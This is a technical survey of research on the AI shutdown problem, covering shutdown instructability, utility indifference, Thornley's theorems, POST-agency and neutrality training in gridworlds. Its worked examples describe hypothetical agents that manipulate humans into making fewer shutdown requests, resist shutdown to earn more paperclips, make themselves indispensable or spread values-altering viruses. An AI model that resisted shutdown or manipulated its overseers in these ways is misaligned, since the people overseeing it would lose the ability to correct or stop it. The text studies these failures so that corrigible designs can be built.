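Carey and Everitt represent the shutdown problem as a chain of causes. The agent takes a first action, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent takes a second action, then shuts down or carries on. The agent counts as shut down only if every agent it has built also stops. The chain ends with U, the utility of the outcome for the human, which may differ from both U_N and U_S. U is zero for a neutral outcome.

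In this model, an agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is obedient. If we set the request to "shut down" by intervention, the agent shuts down with probability 1.
2. It ensures that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, shutdown has a higher expected U than letting the agent continue. She may also request it more often than that.
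3. It is cautious. Shutting it down would give an expected U of at least zero.

The third condition is meant to keep an agent from making itself indispensable, for example by taking over a hospital's power supply so that even a vigilant human would never want the agent to stop.

Carey and Everitt prove that the expected U of a shutdown instructable agent is at least zero. When continuing looks worse than shutdown, the human requests shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The human therefore does at least as well overall as she would if the agent always shut down, and always shutting down is worth at least zero because the agent is cautious.

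They also define a test based on what would happen if the human changed her mind, an idea they take from Alexander Turner. An agent is non-obstructive if it does at least as well for her as shutting down would, even after a change in what she wants and in how she behaves as a result. They prove in Theorem 14 that an agent is non-obstructive under all such changes that leave her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An agent with even a small chance of disobeying fails the test, because there is always a possible utility function for the human that makes disobeying her disastrous.

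The running example is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to value the conversation or not. Continuing is worth 1 if the user values it and −1 if not, and shutting down is worth 0. One version of the bot obeys users without manipulating them. Another manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Both versions keep talking only to users who value the conversation, so both score 0.5 on average.

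Now suppose a user only wants the bot to obey, so continuing is worth 1 if she asked for it and −1 if she asked the bot to stop. The manipulative bot continues only when she asks it to stop, so it scores −0.5, which is worse than shutting down. Earlier, it served users well only because it happened to know what they wanted.

The agent that cuts its shutdown cable for copper also fails the conditions. If "request" means the human's attempt to press the button, the agent is disobedient, because it carries on after the attempt. If "request" means the button's state, the agent might still obey it, but the human no longer counts as vigilant, because the button stays up when she needs it to go down. The definition still allows other kinds of manipulation, however. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human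 might let it continue, because the benefits outweigh the harm.

### Testing indifference against the definition

Carey and Everitt prove a guarantee for the correction term that covers only requests that actually occur, and one for causal indifference that covers any request the designers might set. Both guarantees assume that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant, and the paper's counterexample shows how this assumption can fail.

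In the example, a human wants the agent off with probability 1/2. The agent can manipulate her first, which gains it a little under U_N. If she wants the agent off, the manipulation stops her from asking half the time. Suppose the gain is 0.1, and letting the agent run is worth 1 to her if she wants it on and −3 if she wants it off. (These utilities are a reconstruction that gives the paper's stated result of −1/4.)

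| First action | U_N if we set "no request" | U_S if we set "request" | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate her | 1.1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The agent manipulates her whenever the weight on U_N is above zero. Manipulation lowers the chance of a request from 1/2 to 1/4. The agent gains nothing from that drop, and it obeys every request she makes, but she makes too few and would do better with an agent that always shut down. Olah and Taylor's rule doesn't help, because manipulation is the best action at every q below 1, including the value of 1/4 that manipulation produces.

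Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that meets the definition. It maximises an ordinary reward but considers only policies that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance. They acknowledge a difficulty, which is that vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. Designers who could write that function down could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less need for a button. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, or penalising actions whose effects are large or hard to reverse. It is an open question whether these would ensure vigilance with near certainty.

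### Two requirements that conflict

An impossibility proof from 2023 shows that two natural requirements on an indifferent agent can't both hold. Suppose an agent has a utility function U, and we want it to be indifferent to some event, such as a button press. The requirements are:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
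- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected U than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

An agent that violates the first condition performs its task poorly even when its actions don't affect the event's probability, while one that violates the second will give up utility to make the event more or less likely.

The proof uses an example in which Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can bet on either side by sending a courier with a letter to either country. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also a pacifist and will probably persuade that country's king to surrender. In the table's two-letter labels, the first letter is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

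| Action | Chance that Northland wins | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

We want the agent to be indifferent to who wins. The two requirements then lead it in a circle:

1. NN and NS give Northland the same chance, and NS has the higher expected U. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
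2. SS is better than NS by 0.1 whoever wins. By weak indifference, it prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN give Northland the same chance, and SN has the higher expected U. By sane pure bets, it prefers SN to SS.
4. NN is better than SN by 0.1 whoever wins. By weak indifference, it prefers NN to SN.

A similar example exists for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes. Every indifferent agent must therefore either break one of the requirements in some case or have circular preferences.

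An agent with fixed weights gives each action a single number, so its preferences can't be circular. With equal weights, and the winner set by intervention, NN and SS score 0.5 while NS and SN score 0.4. The agent keeps the two preferences that come from weak indifference but violates sane pure bets. For example, it prefers NN to NS, even though NN's real expected utility is 0.1 and NS's is 0.8. If w is the weight on a Northland victory, NS beats NN only when w is below 0.45, and SN beats SS only when w is above 0.55, so no choice of weights produces both preferences.

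The agent with the 2015 correction term fails the same requirement. In the proof's example, the agent can bet on whether somebody will press its button, using a sealed container that stays closed until long afterwards. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The agent accepts even if a press is almost certain. An agent with equal weights and the do-operator would refuse if U_S also valued paperclips, but would accept if U_S ignored them.

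The do-operator can also lead an agent to break weak indifference, and in some cases it should. Suppose U_N and U_S both assign a value of 10 to a fair coin landing heads, and the agent must connect one of two devices to its button.

| Device | Chance of a press | Expected utility given a press | Expected utility given no press |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 9 | 4 |
| Second | 0.8 | 6 | 1 |

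Weak indifference requires the agent to prefer the first device, and even to give up some utility to get it. But the coin is fair whichever device the agent connects, so this is another case of managing the news. With the do-operator, both devices are worth 5. An agent that uses the do-operator obeys a different version of weak indifference, in which we set the event from outside instead of conditioning on it.

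Olah and Taylor's rule avoids the circle by not ranking the actions. At any given weight, it satisfies both requirements when comparing actions that would produce that weight. As a result, no single action is stable in the war example. If the candidate sends the courier to Northland, the best reply is SS, and if it sends him to Southland, the best reply is NN. The stable policy is to choose NN or SS with equal probability. At that mix, NN and SS each score 0.5 and the other two actions score 0.4, but the agent's real expected utility is only 0.1. A reader of the proof suggested mixing NS and SN equally, which also leaves the war even but has a real expected utility of 0.8. The rule rejects this mix because NN and SS both score higher at even odds.

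### Causal utility mixing

Another reader argued that we shouldn't want to require sane pure bets. Suppose an AI is using nanomedicine to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes everybody love the AI. Sane pure bets favours the virus, because it gets results sooner and hardly anybody would press the button in either case.

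The reader's alternative, "causal utility mixing", adds the do-operator to the fixed-weight rule. The designers choose the weights based on how worried they are at the outset that they will need to shut the AI down. The reader reported that this rule handled every counterexample they had met, including the asteroid.

The do-operator doesn't seem to stop the agent from releasing a virus that rewrites people's values. The virus itself produces the faster results, so they still count when we hold the button unpressed, and the agent releases it unless U_S penalises rewriting people's values. The reader also thought that no utility function could represent such an agent, which would make it irrational in some way. Taylor's three-sided die shows that an ordinary utility function can produce nearly the same behaviour, although the agent's bets about the button would still look irrational to an observer.

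### Thornley's theorems

Thornley's theorems about the shutdown problem cover agents that don't maximise expected utility. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. If it prefers what happens without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof uses the term "lottery" for a probability distribution over ways the future might go, and makes six assumptions:

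1. The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on its other options.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges its actions by the lotteries it predicts they will lead to.
3. It doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.
4. It doesn't care about moving probability between outcomes that it is indifferent between.
5. Its preferences are transitive. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
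6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers to have a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

An agent that scores its actions with the do-operator breaks the sixth assumption, because it gains nothing by making a press less likely, even if it values an unpressed button at 100 and a pressed one at 50. The agent with the die maximises ordinary expected utility, so it satisfies the sixth assumption, but the theorem still doesn't apply to it because its choice affects more than the probability of a press. If it prevents people from pressing the button, any press that still happens is more likely to come from the die.

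The second theorem keeps the first and fifth assumptions and adds completeness, which means that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, a slight improvement to either one creates a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer within lives of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6, so in at least 30 it has a reason to care when it shuts down.

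The third theorem shows that a patient agent will give something up to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the agent would rather discover nothing now and 101 facts in the next step than 50 facts now and none in the next. If it is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and running for an extra step in which it discovers nothing, it will give up the 50 facts to stay on and discover the 101. An agent that wouldn't make such trades couldn't plan ahead well enough to be of much use.

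### Ignoring the probability of each running time

The second and third theorems assume completeness, so a natural response is to build an agent without it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. The agent might always choose 5 facts over 4 in lives of equal length, but choose at random between a short life with 4 facts and a long one with 5.

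In real situations, an agent can only make each possible running time more or less likely, not choose exactly when it will shut down. Thornley argues that a competent agent with these preferences won't give anything up to shift probability from one running time to another, just as somebody who likes two flavours of ice cream equally won't bribe the seller to make one more likely.

His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. It can allow or resist shutdown, and resisting uses up resources that would have made one paperclip.

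| Action | Clips if it runs for one step | Clips if it runs for two steps | Chance of running for two steps | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected clips would resist shutdown. The neutral agent compares the actions separately for each running time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more clip in both cases, so it allows shutdown, however much longer resisting would keep it running.

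Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, to settle cases where each action is better for a different running time. The agent scores an action by adding up its expected utilities given each running time possible under that action, without weighting them by the probabilities of the running times. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The rule also lets the agent invest, because earning a user nothing now and $3 later scores 0 + 3 = 3, while earning $1 now and nothing later scores 1 + 1 = 2.

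This closely resembles fixed weights, with one branch for each possible running time instead of one for a press and one for no press. The weights are part of the utility scales, which the designers set by training the agent to treat certain gambles as equally good. Neutrality+ therefore shares the main drawback of fixed weights. The agent makes the investment even if it has a 0.99 chance of shutting down before the $3 arrives, although investing earns an expected $0.03 instead of $1.

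The agent conditions on its running time instead of setting it by intervention, so it can treat a long life as evidence. Suppose that if it resists and survives, it takes this as a sign of its own power, and expects to make 10 clips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 against 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley, who credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting such cases, gives four reasons to expect little trouble from them:

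- If the agent allows shutdown and survives, it has evidence that people will let it pursue its goals, which may matter more to it than evidence of its power.
- Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore make only a feeble attempt, which would probably fail.
- The effect shrinks as the agent becomes surer of how powerful it is.
- People can make resistance more costly.

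These replies are reasonable for an agent that might misread its own survival. They are less convincing for an outcome pump, where the agent creates the correlation itself. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 20 and has a 0.1 chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 10 on average, so the ticket alone scores −10 for each of two running times, short and long, or −20 in total. Suppose the agent also arranges to shut down early if the ticket loses, using a mechanism that almost never fails. Given a short running time, it has almost certainly lost 20, and given a long one, it has almost certainly gained 80. The plan scores about 60, so the agent buys the ticket and will probably shut itself down early. Learning more about its own power doesn't change this. Setting the running time by intervention would bring the score back to −20.

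The agent may also block its own shutdown by accident. It might build a paperclip factory on top of the button because that is the most convenient site, much as the earlier agent cut its cable for copper. Thornley suggests giving people several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This would help, but a large project could still damage several at once.

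### Training small agents to be neutral

One advantage of this proposal is that researchers can test it by training real systems. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents in nine gridworlds. In their main example, the agent moves around a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A round lasts four steps, or eight if the agent enters a particular square. The agent can reach the coin worth 2 in a short round but needs a long one to reach the coin worth 3.

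The agent's "usefulness" score is the average share of the available coin value that it collects, given the length of the round it chose. Its "neutrality" score is the entropy of its choice of length, a measure of randomness that is highest when the agent chooses short and long rounds equally often. An ideal agent in this gridworld enters the special square half the time and always collects the most valuable coin it can reach.

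The training method gives the agent less reward for a round length it has already chosen often. If it has chosen seven long rounds and three short ones, the formula multiplies the reward for another long round by 0.9² = 0.81 and the reward for another short one by 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent can't tell how many rounds it has played or what it chose in them, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward has the highest possible usefulness and neutrality.

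The agents trained for 131,072 rounds each and learned to be useful and neutral. They didn't need many more rounds than agents with an ordinary reward to learn to collect coins. This is encouraging evidence that the basic behaviour is easy to train. But the agents chose their running time directly, in a world with no lotteries and nobody trying to switch them off. We still need Thornley's argument about what competent agents do to infer from random choices in a grid that such agents would allow shutdown in the real world.

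### Ranking goals instead of weighting them

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate utility functions for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task, in that order of priority. A lower goal can't outweigh a higher one, so no amount of task reward would justify disabling the off switch. The design assumes that the task reward is bounded and that designers can specify or learn each goal accurately enough. A strict ranking also makes small errors matter more. If the agent thought it could make its off switch slightly more accessible by abandoning its task, it would abandon the task.

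### Indifference and humility

A comment on Arbital's *Utility indifference* argues that indifference addresses only the effects of a deeper fault, which is that the agent has no doubt about its goals. As in the off-switch game, an agent that doubted U_N would have its own reason to let people stop it. Designers could then work on that uncertainty instead of trying to balance two utility functions that the agent never doubts.

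The reason to study the switch anyway is that a humble agent can still be wrong about people. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an agent tries to serve a person but is unsure what she wants. She is equally likely to want the first task, the second task, or for the agent to be off. Doing the task she wants is worth 1 to her, doing a task she doesn't want is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent manipulates her, its work is worth an extra 0.1 to her, but she misreports what she wants. The agent is 99 per cent sure that it knows how her reports will change, and so how to correct for the change.

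If the agent leaves the human alone and does what she asks, her expected utility is 0.67. The agent expects to raise this to 0.72 by manipulating her and correcting her reports, so it does that. But if it is wrong about how she misreports, her utility is −0.6, and it starts on a task when she wants it switched off. The agent allowed for uncertainty about her wishes but not about its model of her, and it overrode the request that could have corrected the mistake.
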